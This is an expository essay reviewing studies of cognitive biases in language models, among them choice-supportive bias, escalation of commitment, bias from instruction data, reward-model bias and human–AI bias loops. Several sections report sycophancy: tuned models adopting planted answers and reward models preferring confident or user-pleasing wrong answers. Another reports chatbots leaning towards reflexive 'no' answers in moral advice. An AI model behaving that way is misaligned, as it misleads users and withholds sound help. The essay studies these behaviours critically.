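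The main study had 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instructions. In half, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could "freely choose" between a positive and a negative essay, but added that one kind would be more useful because they already had more of the other. Experimenters often use this wording with people, who usually follow the hint but feel that the decision was theirs.

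The table shows the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole study.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Offering a choice slightly raised the ratings even after the essays on statistics, which makes choice seem to matter more for the positive essays. Relative to the ratings after the statistics essays, the positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one. The negative essay lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09. The choice therefore added nearly 0.3 in each direction, and about three-quarters of the total shift occurred without it.

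Lehr and colleagues also report effect sizes relative to the spread of answers within each group. The positive essay had an effect of 2.0 when GPT-4o was told to write it and 2.7 when it was given a choice, and the negative essay had effects of 1.4 and 1.8, which they call much larger than the effects in people. But repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect size. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found effects as large as 21.6 when they set models to answer with little randomness, while no effect in the human replication project they used for comparison exceeded 2. The effect sizes for GPT-4o therefore don't show that it changed its opinion more than a person would.

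Lehr and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's ratings shifted more when it had a choice because it wrote better essays. They had Claude 3.5 score the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these scores hardly reduced the effect of choice.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the model did not need to write the essay for its ratings to change. They repeated the first, smaller Putin study three times, and in some conversations they supplied the essay in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. A favourable text in the context is apparently enough to make later text more favourable, whoever wrote it.

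This could explain most of the shift, but not the extra 0.3, because the first study did not compare choice with orders. On that point, Cummins and colleagues argue that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that there is no evidence that the "freely choose" effect is any different. The objection is reasonable, because the two prompts differed in tone and content as well as in whether they offered a choice. Testing several wordings of each would help answer it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

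### The textbook account or human behaviour?

GPT-4o thus showed an effect of free choice that 39 laboratories could not find in people. Its ratings fit the account in psychology textbooks better than they fit the students' answers, possibly because it learned from the textbooks. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models can copy a bias from texts describing it, which could happen here even if the texts were wrong about people.

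Ordinary writing in the training text could have the same result. Someone who freely writes in praise of Putin probably admires him, whereas someone under orders may not. A model that has learned this could rate Putin higher after a "free" essay even if no writer in its training text had changed their mind. A third possibility is that free choice does matter in everyday life, where more is at stake than in a five-minute task, and the training text reflects this.

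Other experiments have also found effects in models that did not appear in people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and GPT-4 sometimes produced a significant result where the original study had found none.

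If the textbook explanation is right and models repeat the literature, they should also reproduce published findings that later failed to replicate. Saynova and colleagues gave four models the questions from 14 studies, of which nine had held up in a large replication project and five had not. The three small open models rarely reproduced the five failed findings. In twelve tests at different levels of randomness, they reproduced none in nine tests and one in each of the other three. This is only weak evidence against the textbook explanation, because the models also missed many of the findings that had held up.

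GPT-4o's results were less reassuring. At the highest randomness setting Saynova and colleagues used for it, their figures imply that it reproduced three of the four findings that had failed to replicate and only two of the six that had replicated. At each of the two lower settings, it reproduced one of the failed findings. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The replication project published its results in 2018, so the models may have learned about the failures as well as the original claims.

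Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, uses a more direct method, running each experiment with and without its name in the prompt, and in both its textbook form and a version with invented content. One is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer.

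When told the experiment's name and that it had an agreeable personality, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2% of the time if the task used lines, but 3.8% of the time if it used invented strings of symbols. That looks more like recall of a famous experiment than a general tendency to conform. Bose warns, however, that the name might simply act as an instruction, and that a model could know how an experiment generally goes well enough to apply it to new material.

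The same method would suit the Putin experiment, because its wording came from studies of people and GPT-4o might recognise it even without a label. Researchers could ask for essays about an invented politician and convey the choice in unfamiliar words. If the effect of choice disappeared, GPT-4o was probably matching a familiar script in the original experiment. If the effect remained, researchers could ask the model how likely another writer, who had either volunteered or followed orders, was to admire the politician. A similar gap between the two cases would suggest that the model infers a writer's attitude from whether the writer chose to write the essay.

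Giving models the tuition-fee task would allow a direct comparison with people. Offering a choice should increase the shift if models follow the textbook account, but not if they respond as the students did. Any new wording would also need a new human test, because models and people can respond differently to small changes in meaning, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*.

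The results also depend on how researchers set up the model. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people, run by language models, that follow rules for behaviour based on dissonance, self-perception or a related theory. A minimal version without these rules showed no change of attitude in any condition. A simulation may therefore confirm dissonance theory only because its designers built the theory into it.

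### Investing more in a failing division

In Barry Staw's 1976 study, business students played a financial executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how that division had performed over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first. Students gave the most money to the division funded first when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

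This is escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) cites later research that supports it, along with case studies of the Sydney Opera House, the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver's airport. The case studies show that failing projects can attract more money, but contracts, politics or a realistic hope of recovery could also explain the extra spending.

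Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiment also applies to Staw's design. Students who picked a division presumably saw more promise in it than in the other, whereas those who inherited a predecessor's choice had no such reason to favour it. A fairer comparison would be with students who preferred the same division but had not been responsible for the decision.

*The Impact of Hiring Directors' Choice-Supportive Bias and Escalation of Commitment* (Zorn and colleagues, 2020) tests for a similar pattern in real companies. When performance was poor, boards with more directors who had helped hire the chief executive were more lenient over the executive's pay and dismissal. Zorn and colleagues attribute this to choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment.

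These decisions had real consequences, unlike Staw's, but nobody assigned the directors at random. Directors who hired the chief executive may know more about why results are poor, or have closer ties to that person. Their share of the board also tends to shrink as directors leave, and a board may reasonably give a newer chief executive longer to succeed. Researchers can adjust for the chief executive's time in the job, but adjusting for what the directors know is much harder.

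### Models as investors and advisers

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini 2,000 times. The table shows how much of the new $20 million the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini made the first investment | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor made it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

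o4-mini based its funding on performance and gave a failing division slightly less when it had picked that division itself, the opposite of Staw's result. But only when the model had made the first investment did the prompt warn that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. That warning could have made it more cautious about the failing division, hiding a small tendency to put more money into its own choice.

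Bose also found no sign of the related sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent makes people more willing to continue. In 12 versions of his test, mentioning an earlier investment changed how often gpt-oss-120B chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. But the questions were easy, because they stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models did recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected returns favoured stopping.

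Naming the sunk-cost experiment didn't produce the effect either, although naming Asch's experiment had made the same model conform. This may be because people usually write about sunk costs to warn against them. A model trained on many such warnings may have learned the correct answer along with the description of the bias.

In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. After losses, it supported a plan to reinvest in the failing division in none of 500 attempts, but it supported moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time. After gains, it supported moving money out of the successful division 85.8% of the time and reinvesting in it just 5.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, where o4-mini gave successful divisions most of the money, and there may be a problem with how the researchers coded the answers. The result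 is therefore weak evidence that a model would talk a real investor out of escalating.

In the third study, two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages, always after losses. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 discussions when one was the vice-president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% of 251 when they were equals. Each copy might have treated the other's agreement as independent support, or the accumulating arguments might have made the original choice look better. But the paper's figures for how the pairs divided the money are inconsistent. The average share for one division is listed as 0.462 and 0.992 in the two groups, which would give about 0.73 overall, but the paper reports 0.487. The difference between the groups should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

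In the final study, o4-mini invested heavily in a failing division, but this was not necessarily escalation. The prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed the division for over 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, feared for his job, and held stock options tied to the division. Over 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, although its rival was doing better.

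Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, not with results from a version of the story with fewer pressures. The stock options alone could give the executive a selfish reason to support the division, even if he had never championed it. The model had also made no earlier decision of its own and was playing a character whose loyalties the prompt described. Removing the stock options while keeping the 20 years of support would help to show whether the model was responding to the character's past commitment or his financial interest.

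## Swapping training data to find where the biases come from

Models sometimes show biases that people in the same experiment lack, as GPT-4o did after its "free" essay, so a model's bias doesn't have to come from human writers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky looked for the source of models' biases by swapping the example answers that two models learned from during instruction tuning.

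Itzhak and colleagues started with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two pretrained models with publicly available training data. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each model on each collection separately and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to produce 12 models.

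If biases come from the example answers, models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, models built on OLMo should have similar biases whichever collection they were tuned on, and so should models built on T5.

### Scoring a bias from −1 to 1

Itzhak and colleagues scored the models on 32 biases by comparing their answers to two versions of a question. In one anchoring test, the model plays a quality manager who must decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. In the control version, the model only has to give a percentage. In the treatment version, it must first answer whether it intends to allocate more than 74%.

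For most of the biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model answers 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version, its score is (70 − 50) / 70, or about 0.29. A positive score means the added sentence moved the answer in the direction of the human bias, and a negative score means it moved the answer the other way. The researchers averaged about 1,000 such comparisons per bias and treated averages within 0.088 of zero as noise.

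The table shows results for three of the biases, averaged over three seeds. The framing effect occurs when a change in wording alone, such as from "90% survival" to "10% mortality", changes the answer. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain.

| Bias | OLMo, tuned on Tulu-2 | OLMo, tuned on Flan | T5, tuned on Tulu-2 | T5, tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
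| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The framing effect depended on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the example answers. Loss aversion showed the opposite pattern, but a few of the 32 biases could do so by chance.

Choice-supportive bias was not among the 32. The most similar bias on the list, escalation of commitment, stayed within the noise in all four combinations. So the experiment can't show where models get a tendency to favour their own choices, whatever it shows about the origin of other biases.

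### Which models resemble each other?

Itzhak and colleagues compared all the biases at once by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. They grouped the points once by pretrained model and once by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted.

Their main measure, the silhouette score, takes a model's average distance to the other group, subtracts its average distance to its own group, and divides the result by the larger of the two distances. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, while a score near 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

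Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretraining did significantly better than shuffled labels. An algorithm that sorted the models by similarity, without information about their training, also split them into OLMo and T5 models, with two exceptions.

Grouping the models by pretraining scores clearly higher than grouping them by instruction data, but 0.104 is still low. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.25 indicates little or no real structure. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. When the researchers used 6,000 scores from individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, both groupings scored higher than shuffled labels, at 0.066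 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, so the instruction data did have some effect.

Random variation accounts for part of the weakness. The three T5 models tuned on Flan differed only in their random seeds, yet they scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. Noise like this makes any grouping look worse.

The tuning may also have been too light. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The T5 model its developers fully tuned on Flan scored 0.44 on the framing effect and 0.86 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The lightly tuned versions averaged 0.11 and 0.19. The instruction data might have mattered more with fuller tuning.

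### What differs besides the text

OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. OLMo reads from left to right and learned to predict the next token. T5 is larger, has a component that reads the whole prompt in both directions, and learned mainly by filling in gaps. Any of these differences could make OLMo models resemble each other and differ from T5 models, even if both had learned from the same text. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge the difference in architecture as a limitation.

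Their replication, which used six models that other groups had fully tuned, partly addresses this objection. Three were based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, pretrained models of the same size and similar design. Grouping the six by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.096, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.014, much as before. The pattern can therefore appear without a large difference in architecture and without light tuning.

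But six models are too few for a convincing test. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so the correct division would fit best by chance one time in ten. The paper reports no significant result for the replication. Also, one team had tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so the Mistral models might resemble each other partly because of that team's tuning.

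A cleaner experiment would pretrain two copies of the same model on different text, then tune them identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but rejected it as too expensive. Their results make it likely that something about a pretrained model affects which biases it shows after tuning, but do not show that this effect comes from human bias in the pretraining text.

### Biases that appear after pretraining

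The same paper contains evidence that tuning affects bias. Before tuning, OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on three measures of bias, and T5 between −0.03 and 0.09. After their developers tuned them, the models' scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. One of the measures used valid arguments to test for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. On this measure, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50.

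This is consistent with the result of the swap. Pretraining could determine the direction of a model's bias, and tuning could bring that bias out. Itzhak and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way, with later training revealing and modifying a latent bias from pretraining. The swap can't show how much bias tuning adds overall, because all 12 models had gone through instruction tuning, and an effect that both collections produced would not show up as a difference between groups.

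In an earlier study (2024), Itzhak, Belinkov, Stanovsky and Nir Rosenfeld found that instruction-tuned models showed biases that were weaker or absent in their pretrained versions. But tuning does not always add bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which some intuitive errors that earlier GPT models made weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Research on moral advice gives a clearer example of a bias that appears after pretraining. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" even when a rewording had reversed what "no" meant. In an example from 404 Media's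 *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might say no to leaving the call to help, and also no to staying on it.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Further training therefore doesn't always produce these biases, and the cause is probably something specific to making a chatbot. Maier blames efforts to align the model with what its developer and users considered good behaviour.

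Annotators could reward this inconsistency without being inconsistent themselves. One might find a cautious "no" to leaving the call reasonable, and another might think the same of a kind "no" to staying. Neither would see the contradiction without comparing the two answers. Maier similarly warns that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases.

The preference for "no" may have a simpler cause than the name suggests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) points out that the verdict, the answer word and its printed position coincide in a yes-or-no question. A model's "no" might therefore reflect a judgment against the action, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards whichever option comes last. Reversing the question does not fully separate these possibilities.

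### Sticking to a planted answer, before and after tuning

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to choice-supportive bias. They gave multiple-choice questions to the pretrained and tuned versions of five models. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with a misleading cue. One cue was a fake earlier reply in which the model chose a wrong option, and another was a user's remark favouring a wrong option. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

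The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the planted one. The percentages come from the paper's counts and leave out cases where a model switched to some other option.

| Model | Pretrained, own supposed answer | Tuned, own supposed answer | Tuned, user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 72.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 38.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 66.6% | 36.6% |
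| OLMo 2 7B | 8.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% |

In four of the five model families, tuning seems to turn a model that ignores an answer presented as its own earlier one into a model that often adopts it. All five tuned models also adopted such answers more often than answers the user suggested. The two cues differ in form as well as source, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

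Gupta and colleagues also calculated, for each cue, the average difference in the models' activations between cases where the model gave in and cases where it did not. In the tuned Llama, the differences for the two cues pointed in partly opposite directions, so sticking to its own answer and agreeing with the user do not appear to be the same tendency in that model.

OLMo 2's developers have released versions from several stages of tuning, which helps show when the change happened. Across all the cues, the share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% after pretraining to 57.7% after training on example answers, the largest change between any two released stages. The developers hadn't yet used any preference comparisons, so human ratings can't have been the main cause for this model.

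However, the low figures in the first column may partly reflect pretrained models' failure to answer the questions. On a small test with misleading worked examples, the pretrained Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models each kept 81 correct answers and lost none. Four different models are unlikely to know the same number of answers, but they would get this result if they all chose the same letter every time. In that case, their correct answers were luck and no cue could have swayed them. Gupta and colleagues note that pretrained models often fail to produce a usable letter when a prompt contains a misleading argument. Some of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore be that the tuned models had learned to answer the question.

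If so, Qwen may be the most informative case, since its pretrained version evidently responded to the prompts. It abandoned nearly all its correct answers when the prompts presented a different answer as its own, and tuning made it much less likely to do so. But Qwen's pretraining was unusual because its developers used earlier tuned models to filter the text and write some of it. Qwen may therefore have learned behaviors that come from tuning before its own tuning began. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it.

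### Bias in the reward model

Biases may also come from training on human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that annotators' biases become part of the reward model, which can lead the final model to reproduce or amplify them. It proposes giving biased judgements less weight.

Reward models have biases that could matter for advice. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same wrong answers introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer contained that phrase, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

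Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when a user suggested a wrong answer. They used only questions that a reward model got right without the suggestion. The five models still preferred the reply that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to sound certain about Mill Street when it has little reason to be, or to approve of whichever flat Anna says she wants. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots to test this. They also did not examine the annotators' judgements, so the biases might not have come from the annotators.

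A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of what it learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The models then scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

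The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed with more preference data and largely disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons. In a further experiment, Qwen still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. Preferring love to freedom is not a cognitive bias, because neither answer is wrong by any standard. But the experiment shows that a reward model's preference need not come from the people whose judgements trained it, so cleaning up those judgements might not remove a bias the model had before that training.

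### Order effects without biased text

Some biases may not come from human judgement. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of research on models' errors, lists model design as a third cause of cognitive bias, alongside pretraining text and human feedback. Its example is causal masking, a rule in most language models that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

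Suppose Anna pastes in the Mill Street listing and then the one for Park Road. The model can compare Park Road's kitchen with Mill Street's as it processes the second listing, but it had no access to Park Road when it processed the first. The first listing also feeds into more of the computation. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the first token can influence the processing of all 100, while the last can influence only its own. If Anna swaps the listings, she reverses these advantages, and the model may give a different recommendation even though the facts are the same.

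Song and colleagues cite research suggesting that this design creates a tendency towards order effects whatever the training data. Training can strengthen or weaken the tendency, and it need not always favour the first option. The part of T5 that reads the prompt has no such mask, which makes comparing OLMo and T5 even harder. Some of the 32 biases, including anchoring, depend on what comes first, so the two models could differ on them for reasons unrelated to their training data.

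Causal masking explains less about choice-supportive bias. It lets a model's pick influence its later description of the options, but it doesn't require that influence to be favourable. The model could just as easily become more critical of its pick, and the most plausible reason it usually doesn't is its training.

### Learning from the reasons people give

Models do not pick up every bias of the people who wrote their training text, though that text is an obvious possible source of their biases. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about cause and effect. Suppose a friend is late, either because the train was delayed or because they overslept. If you learn that the train was delayed, you should think it less likely that your friend overslept. People tend to lower their estimate too little, but most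 of the models lowered theirs much more than the students did.

People also tend to assume that one cause makes another more likely, even after reading that the two are independent, but most of the models did not. The students' answers were not necessarily worse, since they may have been allowing for causes that the questions left out. Still, training on human text did not reproduce these habits, perhaps because people rarely write down such estimates. They write down their reasons for a choice far more often, in reviews, recommendations and arguments.

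In their paper on removing choice-supportive bias by retraining, Zhuang and colleagues propose that models acquire the bias because favourable reasons consistently accompany chosen options in training data, so models learn to link being chosen with being good. People write many of these reasons after choosing, and they can readily give reasons even for choices they did not make.

This can happen even if the writers are not biased. Suppose 80 of 100 people who bought a phone praise its battery, compared with 30 of 100 who considered it and bought another. The gap could arise even if all of them are honest, because people who liked the battery were more likely to buy the phone. Training text can therefore contain the same selection problem that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiment. A model would be right to predict praise after "I bought this phone", but it would make an error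 if it applied the same pattern to a phone that it had picked almost at random, or to neutral traits that researchers had assigned by chance.

Zhuang and colleagues state this explanation but do not test it, and the other evidence is mixed. If models learn the habit from ordinary text, pretrained models should already have it. Qwen's pretrained version did adopt the answer presented as its own earlier one, but the other four pretrained models did not, and it is unclear whether they could do the task. Kumaran and colleagues found no bias towards the visible answer when they attributed it to another model, although the explanation might seem to predict that a model will favour any chosen option, no matter who chose it.

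That result is not decisive either, because people defend their own choices more than other people's, and a model could learn to do the same from text. Since learning from text could explain both results, it needs a more direct test. Retraining a model to change its behaviour is not enough, because new examples can suppress a bias whatever its original cause.

A direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a small model on text that differed in one respect. In one version, writers would praise what they had chosen, as they usually do, and in the other they would describe chosen and rejected options equally favourably. Both copies would then get the same tuning and the same evaluation test, with randomly assigned neutral traits. If only the first copy described its own choices more favourably, the habit would have come from the text. If both did, the cause would have to be in the tuning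 or the design of the model. No one appears to have run this experiment, so it remains a plausible inference that models learn the habit from human reasoning.

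## A bias passed from people to a machine and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a small image classifier to follow a bias from people into a machine and from the machine into other people. Researchers can easily retrain such a classifier and choose every label it learns from, whereas pretraining two language models on different text is expensive.

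Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether, on average, they looked more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph, so the researchers knew the right answer, which was "sad" for exactly half of the sets. The experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each. They answered "sad" 53.1% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a classifier on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets. It answered "sad" 65.3% of the time.
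3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. After each answer, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own.

In the third stage, people changed their answer about a third of the time when the classifier's answer differed from theirs. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.7% in the first 50 sets to 61.4% in the last 50. People may simply have learned that "sad" was usually a good guess, which would be sensible if they thought the classifier was better at the task.

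The paper describes this as a feedback loop, but its experiment covered only one cycle. Nobody trained a second classifier on the judgements from the third stage, so the results don't show whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or shrunk. People also tended to correct themselves when working on their own. In the first stage, the share of "sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the rest.

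### Human partners

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the classifier. Fifty people studied 100 judgements from the first stage and then judged ten new sets. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the people they had learned from. Another 50 people worked with these judgements, as the third group had with the classifier's, and developed no reliable bias.

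This could be because the human partners were less biased than the classifier, or because participants listen less to people than to machines. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave two more groups of 50 a false description of their partner.

| Real partner | Described as | Rise in "sad" first answers, in points | Changed answer when partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
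| Classifier | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 | 11.3% |

The partner's description strongly affected whether people gave way in a particular case. What they learned over time depended more on the partner's actual answers, although believing the partner was an AI also added to the bias as the experiment went on. A machine can therefore pass on a bias even to people who don't know it is a machine.

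### Why the classifier exaggerates

The classifier increased the bias from three percentage points to 15 because it learned to predict people's labels as accurately as possible. Suppose that 53% of the labels are "sad" and that the pictures give no clue to which ones. A classifier that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of the labels, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Always answering "sad" is therefore the most accurate rule, and it increases the bias from three points to 50.

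Real pictures give some clues, so the exaggeration is smaller. In a hypothetical group of 100 sets of faces, 35 are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are hard to judge. People label the clear ones correctly 80% of the time and label the hard ones "sad" 60% of the time.

| Sets of faces | Number | People answer "sad" | The most accurate rule answers "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35 | 28 | 35 |
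| Hard to call | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Clearly happy | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 65 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a rule that always picks the likelier label can turn 53% into 65%. In hard cases, where people lean only slightly toward one label, the rule picks that label every time. The noisier the labels, the more often a slight lean decides the answer.

Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the classifier on other sets of labels. The last two columns show how far the share of "sad" answers exceeded 50%.

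| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for a few switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The classifier did not amplify the same small bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it classified every set of faces as sad when the labels were otherwise random.

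Pretraining a language model does not in itself reward this kind of exaggeration. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If 53% of writers in some situation write "sad", the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "sad" a probability of 53%. That penalty is about 0.69, compared with about 2.17 for a model that gives "sad" a probability of 99%. A model that picks words with the same probabilities as the writers will reproduce their lean toward "sad" without enlarging it.

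The lean can still grow later. If an application always takes the most probable word, the answer will be "sad" every time, just as with the classifier. Training on human feedback can have a similar effect, because it pushes a model towards whatever scores slightly higher. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that models typically show larger biases than the people they learned from, but the sunk-cost effect was far weaker in gpt-oss-120B than in people.

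### Accurate, biased and noisy partners

People also learn from an accurate machine. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage moved from left to right. Participants worked with three simple programs for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage, one answered about 25 points too high, and one made random errors of the same average size as the biased program's. In each trial, people gave their own estimate before seeing the program's, so they could not copy it.

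With the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 points too high on average to 2.7. The noisy program produced no reliable bias, although its errors were as large as the biased program's. People evidently picked up the direction of a program's errors, and random errors have no consistent direction.

The effect was modest, since people took on less than a tenth of the program's bias. It was larger, at about five points, among 50 people who worked only with the biased program for five blocks of trials, and they became more biased as they went on. In a matching group of 50 who saw only the accurate program, the average error fell by 3.6 points.

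People in the main experiment said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures both had influenced them equally. If people don't notice a biased program's influence, they have little reason to correct for it.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one of which was a White man. They chose him 32.4% of the time before seeing some of the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. No set of faces had a right answer, so the result is clearer evidence that the pictures influenced people's choices than that they led people into error.

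### After the machine is gone

Glickman and Sharot left open how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had looked at how people decide just after they lose the machine's help. They invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient was ill, and for the rest it was the reverse.

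In their second experiment, 100 people saw a label from a supposed AI above each of 60 pictures, while 99 others worked without labels. The labels were right for 50 pictures and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Those ten were harder than the others, but people working without labels still got only 6% of them wrong. Both groups then saw 25 more pictures, all without labels.

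The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of picture that the AI always got wrong. It includes a third experiment from the same paper and a later one from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026).

| Experiment | With the AI's labels | After the AI was gone | People who had had no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
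| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |

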